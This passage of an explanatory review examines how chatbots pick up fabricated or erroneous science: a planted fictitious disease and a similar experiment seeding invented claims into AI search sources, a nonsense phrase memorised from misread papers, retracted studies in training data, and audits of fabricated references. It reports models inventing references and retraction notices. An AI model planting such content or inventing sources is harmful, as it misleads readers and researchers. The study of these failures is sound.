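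*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026. On April 10, three days after *Nature* reported the hoax, Preprints.org withdrew the trial report by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, which it had posted 23 months earlier. The withdrawal notice gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

The server's editorial office responded five days later with *Preprints in the Age of AI*, which lists safeguards added since 2024: closer checks for inconsistencies in author details, rules on disclosing the use of AI, and a larger role for the advisory board in screening. The office asks AI developers to distinguish better between types of source, and objects that fabricated submissions strain a system built for open exchange. The complaint is fair, but the office doesn't explain how the trial report passed screening. The server posted the report two days after submission, and a check of publication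 ethics should include reading the funding statement.

### Did the chatbots search or remember?

Osmanovic Thunström mainly attributes the answers to training data, particularly Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. She also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet. The dates fit this second explanation better, at least for the early answers.

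| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | First blog post about bixonimania |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT mention the disease |
| April 26, 2024 | Machine learning preprint goes online |
| May 6, 2024 | Trial preprint goes online |
| November 27, 2024 | *Cureus* publishes the article that cites the trial |
| March 30, 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that article |
| April 7, 2026 | *Nature* reports the hoax |
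| April 10, 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the trial |

The April answers came at most six and a half weeks after the first blog post. Developers usually need months to turn collected text into a released model, so the word was almost certainly not in the training data of the models behind those chatbots. The chatbots must have found it through search or taken it from the user's question. Later models could have learned it, because training data collected from the web in the second half of 2024 may include the blog posts, both preprints and the *Cureus* article.

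The dates also limit what the case shows about preprints. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that chatbots gave preprints as much weight as they did. But the trial wasn't online in April 2024, and the machine learning preprint was online only for the last five days of the month, so blog posts alone may have produced the first answers. An answer that included the figure of 1 in 90,000 would be better evidence that the preprint mattered, provided the blog posts didn't contain the figure too. She also thinks the citation in *Cureus* made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but nobody compared answers from before and after the citation, and it came seven months too late to explain the first ones.

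A newer experiment supports the idea that invented claims can reach chatbot answers through search. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Most of the other topics they planted didn't get through, which matters just as much. Bixonimania attracted attention because it worked, and if most invented claims fail, one famous success makes chatbots seem easier to fool than they are.

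The bixonimania case had no control. Chatbots sometimes accept the premise of a user's question, so some of the answers to direct questions might have sounded confident even if nobody had posted anything about the disease. Osmanovic Thunström could have tested this by asking about a second invented disease that appeared nowhere on the web. In a fuller experiment, researchers would invent twenty diseases, assign each at random to a blog, a preprint server, both or neither, and ask the same questions with search on and off. That would show how often the chatbots repeat each type of source and whether a preprint has more influence than a blog.

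The case shows that three major chatbots could present a fictitious disease as real when only a handful of web pages mentioned it. It doesn't show how often chatbots make this mistake, and nobody can rerun it because many articles have explained the hoax online since April 2026. Several chatbots now answer correctly, but they may be finding those articles, which wouldn't help them with the next invented disease.

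### Merged columns and a missing dot

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense, but it was not planted, as bixonimania was. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard method that forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a sample. "Vegetative" describes plant growth, or bacterial cells that are growing rather than dormant.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* traces how people noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus commented on it on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, then found several more examples, mostly in papers with authors from Iran. He also found a possible origin in a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative" in the left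 column sits opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the gap produces the phrase.

A second possible origin is Farsi, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, as Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) point out in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. Papers from 2017 and 2019 by Iranian researchers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, probably because someone mistyped or mistranslated "scanning".

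By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. The one the Russian chemist had spotted matched a Telegram advertisement selling authorship. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, citing problems including compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases. The publisher MDPI corrected the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy".

Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a paper about bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov replied that bacterial cellulose isn't a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues. Before the correction, a reader who trusted the journal could have concluded from the editor's explanation that the method existed.

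Research-fraud investigators use such odd wording to find suspect papers. The best-known examples are tortured phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which authors create by swapping words for synonyms so that plagiarism software won't recognise copied text. Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener* describes a tool that searches 130 million publications a week for these phrases and has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. The tool now searches for "vegetative electron microscopy" as well. But it can only find phrases that somebody has already noticed, and it can't detect a lost minus sign or a wrong digit, because these errors don't produce an odd phrase.

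### Which models complete the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology tested whether language models had learned the error. They gave models snippets from the original 1950s papers and checked how the models continued them. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the nonsense phrase. GPT-3, from 2020, produced it consistently, and the researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In one test on a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

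The researchers then compared the models' training data. OpenAI had named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3, and Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the phrase had most likely reached the models through it. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* goes further, saying they had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory that the misread page got into training data and then into new papers.

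The test supports the first half of that theory quite well, because a model that continues a damaged text with the same damage was very probably trained on it or a copy of it. The argument for Common Crawl is weaker. GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training data, so GPT-2 could have been trained on the phrase without memorising it.

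The papers from 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3, so a language model of that kind can't have put the phrase in them. The paper that the Russian chemist noticed was already in print when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, although its authors could have used an earlier GPT-3 tool. Most of the papers Magazinov found had authors in Iran, which the one-dot difference in Farsi explains better than a glitch that would affect users of any language. Some later papers may well have got the phrase from a chatbot, and paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) also copy from each other.

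The researchers prompted the models with text from the pages that contained the error. This is a good way to detect memorised text, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would suggest vegetative electron microscopy to somebody who asked how to photograph cellulose. To measure that, researchers would have to ask ordinary questions about microscopy and count how often the phrase appeared.

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" that is nearly impossible to remove. Deleting every page that contains it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake, including their own. But a model trained on those articles might learn that the phrase is an error. Snoswell and colleagues published in April 2025 and didn't test any model trained after the phrase became famous. An error that nobody has written about would probably persist longer.

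### Retracted papers in training data

Unlike the hoax and the nonsense phrase, retracted papers have an official record of what is wrong with them. The journal publishes a notice, and the Retraction Watch database lists it. The record helps a model only if the training data includes it along with the paper.

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a collection of scientific texts that developers use to train open models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, including almost half of those in health and biology. In a checked sample of 145, 115 (79%) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

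Gracia matched papers by title and year. The matching rule failed its first accuracy check, with 25 of 30 matches correct, but a larger check found 145 of 150 correct. An AI model, Claude, did the reading and classification, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. These concerns don't make a large error in the 12,200 likely, but the 79% depends on a small sample.

A retracted paper's findings aren't always false. Among the matched papers, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22%, plagiarism for 11%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. (A notice can give several reasons.) A plagiarised finding may be sound, since the original researchers presumably obtained it honestly. When a model discusses a retracted paper, it should say that the journal retracted it and, if possible, why.

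Researchers, too, often cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. Gracia drew a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier and found that other researchers had cited 53% of them a year or more after the retraction. Of 24 such citations whose text could be checked, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. A model trained on the citing papers would learn the retracted findings from them as well.

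### ChatGPT's 6,510 reports

A chatbot may present a retracted finding without a warning because it has no information about the retraction, or because it has the information and leaves it out. A better prompt can bring out omitted information, but if the chatbot has none, it has to look up the retraction.

Thelwall and colleagues first tested what ChatGPT would mention about problematic papers without being asked. Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* explains that they gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. They asked it to rate the quality of each paper 30 times, producing 6,510 reports. None of the reports mentioned a retraction or a formal concern, and only five mentioned that the study was part of a controversy. ChatGPT rated most of the papers as internationally excellent or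 world-leading.

The total of 6,510 reports makes the evidence look larger than it is, because the 30 reports on each paper repeat the same test. Only 173 of the 217 papers had been retracted. Still, a warning rate of zero over that many papers is striking, especially since Thelwall picked papers that had drawn a lot of attention online, so the models' training data was especially likely to include discussion of the problems.

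In a follow-up, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether specific claims from the retracted papers were true. In almost two-thirds of cases, it answered that the claim was likely to be true, partly true or consistent with research, and it called the claim false in only 1%. Some of those answers may have been right. The lack of any warning in the quality reports is a clearer failure, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT had information about the retractions, because it may have assessed each abstract only on its content.

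### Asking directly

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three open-weight models without web access about 161 of the same papers, all retracted before October 2023. Each model received a title and abstract and had to state whether the article had been retracted, why, and what the retraction notice said.

GPT-OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). All three models' training data ran until at least nine months after the last retraction. The models tended to recognise the same papers. All three missed 125 and all three got 14 right, whereas independent guesses at those rates would average less than one paper that all three got right. So the correct answers probably came from the training data, and most retractions, even famous ones, either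 weren't in the models' stored knowledge or weren't connected to the title and abstract.

The models usually got the details wrong. Gemma 3 correctly reported that *Nature* had retracted a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, but gave fabricated data as a reason. According to the retraction notice, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from, how the measurements were made and how the data were processed. The model seems to have stored something like "this paper is in trouble" and filled in a typical reason for a retraction.

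For comparison, Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles from eight MDPI journals. With full texts, 55 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%) wrongly called an article retracted. With only titles and abstracts, as in the test of retracted papers, 28 of a similar number did so (0.06%). In some of these cases the model invented a complete retraction notice, with a journal name and supposed overlaps with earlier papers.

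On average, the three models answered "retracted" for 15% of retracted papers and 0.06% of the others. By the same arithmetic as for the plant extract trial, that answer multiplies the odds of a retraction by about 260. "Not retracted" multiplies them by about 0.85, so it provides hardly any information. If one paper in a thousand has been retracted, a "retracted" answer raises the probability from 0.1% to about 21%, which is high enough to justify checking, though the answer is still more likely wrong than right. For obscure papers, a "retracted" answer would be weaker evidence, because models would recognise fewer of the real retractions.

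The test may have underestimated what the models had learned about retractions, because the prompt asked for an answer "from its title and abstract". Many of the negative answers cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the text. A model that followed the instruction literally would have ignored what it had learned elsewhere. The 12 to 18% is therefore a lower limit, and rerunning the test without those words would be easy.

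Thelwall tested whether models could tell from a paper's flaws that it deserved retraction, by asking them whether articles contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 97 to 100% of articles, depending on the journal, and GPT-OSS 120B in 58 to 95%. When a model reports errors in nearly every article, those reports can't separate the retracted papers from the rest. The reviews in Pradhan and Goley's experiment had the same problem.

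### Guilt by author

A chatbot that rarely raises false alarms about ordinary articles may still raise them often where they matter more. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that journals had not retracted, and the other 32 were by different researchers called J. Boldt.

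On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers as retracted, against about 4.5% of the papers by other people named Boldt. They were most likely going partly by the author's reputation, which is a sensible reason to check a paper more closely but doesn't show whether it was retracted. When a chatbot labelled one of Boldt's papers "retracted", the odds that it had been retracted rose by a factor of less than three (at most 50% divided by 18%). The factor was about 260 in Thelwall's test, where the intact papers were mostly by people with no such record.

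Three months later, Metze and colleagues asked seven of the chatbots again, with the original prompt and a shorter one. This time the chatbots marked some papers as "worth double-checking" or likely to have been retracted. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. I disagree, because if a chatbot can't look up a paper's status, "check this one" is a more accurate answer than a firm yes or no. The results do show that the same question can get a different type of answer a few months later, which is a reason not to rely on a single reply.

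### Free tools and research tools

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recent. They ran the tests between June and September 2025 and imitated how a researcher might explore a topic. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. They asked every question twice.

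| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper in topic overview without a warning | Repeated questions with a different rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 9% |
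| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 25% |

The last three tools are made for scientific research, and none handled a single paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on their own databases, which may miss new retractions. In the submitted version of the study, OpenEvidence, a search tool for medical professionals, got everything right for 2 of the 13 papers in its field.

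The scoring makes the results harder to interpret. For the first two questions, a tool counted as correct if it didn't mention the retracted paper at all, so a tool could score well because its search failed to find the paper. That may partly explain Copilot's good result on overviews. Labenbacher and colleagues later tested the tools on intact papers and found that they located the right one in up to 90% of cases, but by then the tools had changed. The last question, "Why is this paper retracted?", assumes the answer to the one before it. The questions about status covered only retracted papers, so a tool that called every paper retracted would have scored well on them.

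One of the 15 papers, the 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet and heart disease, also shows why a yes-or-no rating can mislead. Its authors retracted it in 2018 because of problems with randomisation and republished it with a new analysis and broadly the same conclusion. A tool that described the finding as current would have been wrong about the original paper's status but close to right about the evidence.

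### Using a retracted paper and flagging it

One test comes closer to measuring separately whether a model uses a retracted paper and whether it mentions the retraction. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and pointed out the retraction in 46 or 47 of those answers (the table and the text disagree). Grok 3 used 69, according to the table, and flagged 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, mostly because it made up references instead, and didn't flag the retraction.

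"Misuse" is a strong word for this, because the question asks for a particular study, and the retracted one is the correct answer. The warning that the study was retracted matters more, and ChatGPT gave it in a little over 60% of cases and Grok in 46%. None of the models described any of 20 unretracted papers as retracted.

ChatGPT's rate is far above any in Thelwall's tests, probably because it saw the retraction labels in the papers' titles. Yao and colleagues found their papers by searching PubMed, a medical database, for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so a chatbot that searched the web and found the same record would have seen the label. In Thelwall's comparison set, three articles had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts when they had the full text. Yao and colleagues don't report whether the chatbots searched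 the web, so this explanation is a guess.

Gracia tested something similar with errors in European Union law. Gracia gave five models an original passage and its official correction side by side and asked them to choose the one that applied. Without labels, they chose the correction 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each passage was dated and the correction was labelled as a correction, the four larger models chose it 99 to 100% of the time. These were laws rather than papers, and the label practically gave away the answer, as Gracia acknowledges. But the result suggests that current models mostly lack the status information and will use it when it is clearly provided.

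That doesn't rule out models that can recognise a retraction but give no warning unless asked. The earlier experiments with 4chan posts and impossible statistics found models that identified a problem when asked but didn't mention it otherwise. To test this for retractions, researchers could ask a model about a paper's science, then ask in a separate chat whether the paper has been retracted, and count the papers whose retraction it recognised only when asked. Labenbacher and colleagues asked both kinds of question about the same papers, so their recorded answers could provide a first estimate. The totals in the table above aren't enough, because they don't link a tool's answers to the two kinds of question for each paper.

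### What is known about the newest models

No systematic test of this kind seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026 with search enabled. The closest evidence is two examples in McIntosh and Agrawal's *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (2026). In October 2026, they asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a study by food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant and described it as peer-reviewed, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. When asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a protein that regulates immune responses, it recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

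In both cases the user had asked for trustworthy work, so the retraction was directly relevant. But McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the model version, say whether it searched, or report how many other questions they tried. The two failures show that the problem still exists, but not whether it has become rare since the tests of 2025.

Search should help chatbots spot retractions, but the pages it returns may lack a retraction notice, as most of the preprints of retracted papers did. Databases that track retractions are far more complete. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers, had flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample. Those retractions were all at least two years old, and newer ones may not be listed yet. Still, a chatbot that looked up each paper in OpenAlex before citing it would catch most of the retractions that the models in these tests missed, including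 those on pages with no notice.

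## Audits of references and of what they support

A chatbot that looked up every paper before citing it would also notice when a paper doesn't exist. Suppose a chatbot writes that the plant extract lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg and adds a reference. The reference may be fabricated, citing a trial that nobody ran. It may cite the real trial but get the journal, year or co-authors wrong. Or its details may all be right but the article reports a drop of only 2.5 mmHg, which makes the reference an unsupported citation.

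These errors suggest different weaknesses. A model that fabricates a reference has usually written it from stored knowledge, without consulting a document. Wrong details suggest that the model learned only part of a real paper's record and filled in the rest. An unsupported citation can occur even with the right paper in context, if the model misreads it or takes the claim from elsewhere and attaches a convenient link. A database search will expose most fabricated references and wrong details, but a person or a program has to read the paper to find an unsupported citation.

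### References from stored knowledge

For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web access. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a work that the researchers couldn't find in four databases. Another 12.0% gave a real title but no identifier that led to it, 30.9% gave a real title with a working identifier, and in 1.7% the model declined to answer.

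Even the references with working identifiers often contained errors. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was real and the co-authors were invented. This is probably because other papers tend to mention a study by its first author and year, so those details appear in a model's training data far more often than the full list.

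Finding a real paper and describing it correctly were fairly separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a real work with a working identifier about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6% of all its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 19.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of its references.

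The overall rate of 55.4% includes small and old models, and the rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. The test was also unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 missing references were fabrications that Topaz and colleagues had found in published papers. For those passages, the models had no original paper to recall, and possibly no paper fitted the sentence. They don't give a separate fabrication rate for the 19 passages with real references, which would be a better guide to ordinary use.

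On the 50 passages, the models rarely reproduced the published fabricated reference and usually invented a new one. This is mildly reassuring evidence on whether models learn fabricated references from the literature, although some of the models may have finished training before the fabrications appeared in print.

### The *Lancet* audit

Those 50 fabrications came from an audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published as a research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they collected 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, covering January 2023 to February 18, 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, but the audit left out the 23% that had no PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists. That left 97.1 million references.

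CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Software looked up each identifier and compared the record it found with the title and other details in the reference.
2. References that didn't match went through a series of filters to remove false alarms, such as abbreviated titles.
3. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
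4. If a title turned up, the reference counted as a real work with the wrong identifier. If it turned up nowhere, the reference counted as fabricated.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but a paper on urinary surgery had 18 among its 30 references.

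The system's precision, the share of flagged references that really are fabricated, was 91%, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 flagged references are likely to be fabricated. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the researchers did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system catches. The system flagged only one reference in 24,000, and about 9% of those flags were wrong, or about four per million references checked. Filters that strict probably also discard many fabricated references, so recall may well be low.

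The rise is more reliable than the total, since the audit presumably used the same method throughout. Its timing fits the spread of language models, allowing for the months between submission and publication. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills and changes in which journals the archive includes as possible causes, and the audit can't separate these from the effect of language models.

In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane objects that the letter reporting the analysis doesn't explain in enough detail how the AI-assisted screening worked. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, considers inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations a bigger problem than wholly invented ones. The article reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

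Some of the audit's details have already changed in retelling. Retraction Watch's article gives the total as 4,406, with two digits swapped. CIDRAP calls the letter a systematic review and writes that 91% of 2,564 affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but 2,564 is the number of papers that make up that 91%. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, write that the checked references had a DOI or a PubMed identifier, whereas HealthDay and Practical Neurology mention only the PubMed identifier. This last difference matters because the choice of identifier determines which fabrications the audit could find.

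### Why another audit found far more

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 fabricated references appeared in 2025. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used GPT-4o-mini to set aside non-academic works and repair badly extracted titles, and then looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

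They did not label individual references as fabricated. Some real works are missing from every database, so a share of references had always gone unmatched, and that share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat the rise above that level as the fabricated share. Leaving out the adjustments in their regression, this is

*h*<sub>t</sub> = *u*<sub>t</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>,

where *u*<sub>t</sub> is the unmatched share in month *t* and *u*<sub>0</sub> is the share before language models came into wide use. If 1.0% of references went unmatched before and 1.4% do now, the estimate is 0.4%. By August 2025, it had reached 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN (a server for social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

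| | *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | PubMed Central's open-access articles | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central |
| References checked | 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier | 111 million, with or without an identifier |
| What counts as fabricated | Identifier leads to another work and no database has the title | Rise in unmatched titles above the earlier level |
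| Result | 4,046 from January 2023 to February 2026 | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 |

Most of the larger total comes from PubMed Central rather than the preprint servers: 8,140 of the 12,738 fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025. They must have scaled up the PubMed Central figure from their 10% sample, which has only about 280,000 references a month. Papers in the sample average 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% means about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. The two rates therefore differ by a factor of about 27 for much the same literature.

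Much of this gap probably comes from the PubMed identifiers. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could catch it only if its reference carried another paper's identifier. Topaz and colleagues confirm in their later study that the fabrications they found were of this kind. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers' software added many of these identifiers by loose matching, because few journals ask authors for them. Most fabricated references may have no PubMed identifier and so be among the 23% that the audit left out. Fabricated references would need to make up only about 1.2% of that group to account for all of Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

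The estimate could also be too high. It counts any increase in unmatched references as fabrication, even if papers are simply citing more obscure or very recent works. Databases have had years to add the works cited in a 2021 paper, but only months to add those cited in a 2025 paper. Zhao and colleagues report that their results held up in several checks and consider the estimate conservative. Higher rates in arXiv fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) also support their results. The true number for biomedicine is probably much closer to their estimate than to 4,046, but it is less certain than a figure as precise as 146,932 implies.

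Zhao and colleagues also tested whether journals remove fabricated references. They checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The real survival rate could be lower, because some of the unmatched references are presumably real works that the databases lack, and editors have no reason to remove those. Still, peer review is evidently weak evidence that anyone checked the reference list.

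In smaller audits, the share of papers with invalid or fabricated references falls between these two rates or above them. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found an invalid reference in 65, or 1.6% of the whole sample. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference at leading language-processing conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

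### When the audit damages the reference

An audit's own method can also introduce some of the errors it counts. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the preprint, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to nothing. That version took the references from PDF text, where lost spaces had fused identifiers with the words after them, and it extracted no references from 16 of the papers. İlter then took the reference lists from the papers' source files and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%.

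None of the 939 citations labeled as phantoms in the first version was a fabricated reference. Nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers that the first version's analysis had failed to read. A model that learned the 17.0% figure from a copy of the first version would be wrong by a factor of about 120.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cites a real paper on a method called Self-Refine with its correct arXiv identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who clicked the link would reach a real paper on the right subject. An automatic comparison of author names caught only two of the nine.

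Tools that authors and editors can run on a single paper have the opposite problem, raising too many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems ranging from a wrong DOI to a work that couldn't be found. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. If those rates carried over to a literature in which 0.27% of references are fabricated, only about one flag in 200 would point to a fabricated one. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the 33 problems.

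### Cabanac's preprint in *Nature*

Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, the computer scientist behind the Problematic Paper Screener, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. As Naddaf and Quill report, he didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted with two colleagues in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint.

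The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate carbon emissions. Brett Duane, one of its authors, said he and his coauthors had used ChatGPT to help find references and had checked them, but that "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" had slipped in during drafting. In March the journal corrected the reference to cite the preprint. Duane said the error didn't affect the paper's conclusions.

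It is debatable whether this reference was fabricated or only damaged. No paper with those details exists, but the journal could repair the reference because it corresponded to a real work. An auditor who matches titles would have to decide how similar two titles must be, so the number of references counted as fabricated depends partly on that threshold.

The damage also made an unreviewed preprint look like an article in one of the world's most selective journals. A model that takes a journal's name into account, as the models choosing between research articles did, would give more weight to the damaged reference than to the correct one.

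### How often people misquote papers

People misrepresented sources before language models existed. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers compared statements in medical texts with the works cited for them. Of about 32,000 quotations (meaning any claim with a reference, not only word-for-word quotes), 16.9% were wrong in some way. In 8.0% of quotations the error was major, meaning that the source didn't support the claim at all.

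In one major error, authors stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor one, authors misreported "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42 patients. Error rates showed no trend over time but varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Since the quotations date from 1984 to 2022, people made almost all of these errors.

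*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, reported a higher total error rate of 25.4%, but most of the difference comes from the denominator, not from a later improvement in accuracy. Papers cited each reference 1.56 times on average in the studies that counted. If a study finds 24 errors in the use of 100 references, the error rate is 24% per reference but about 15% per quotation, because those references are cited about 156 times. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the studies in the 2015 analysis, they got 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction and estimated 14.5%.

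Some of these errors probably come from citing papers without reading them, but a wrong quotation doesn't prove this, because a careless reader can make the same mistake. Baethge and Jergas also found that 5.3% of quotations were secondary, meaning that an author cited, for example, a review article for a result that the review took from another paper. A secondary quotation suggests that the author didn't read the original, though some authors may have read it and cited the review for convenience.

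Fabricated references are much better evidence of citing without reading, since nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they couldn't link to any real publication, though other papers already cited them. Some authors probably copied these references from each other, and others may have got the same fabricated reference from a chatbot.

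### Unsupported citations in AI answers

Web search should prevent most fabricated references, because the model can copy the details from a page it has found, but the page may not support the claim. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that splits an answer into statements and checks each one against the sources cited for it. The researchers used it to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions.

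Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers weren't fully supported. These two figures imply that unsupported statements cluster in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, rather than about half.

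SourceCheckup uses a language model to do its checking. In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That is good for a judgement of this kind, but 12% disagreement is large compared with an error rate of 30%.

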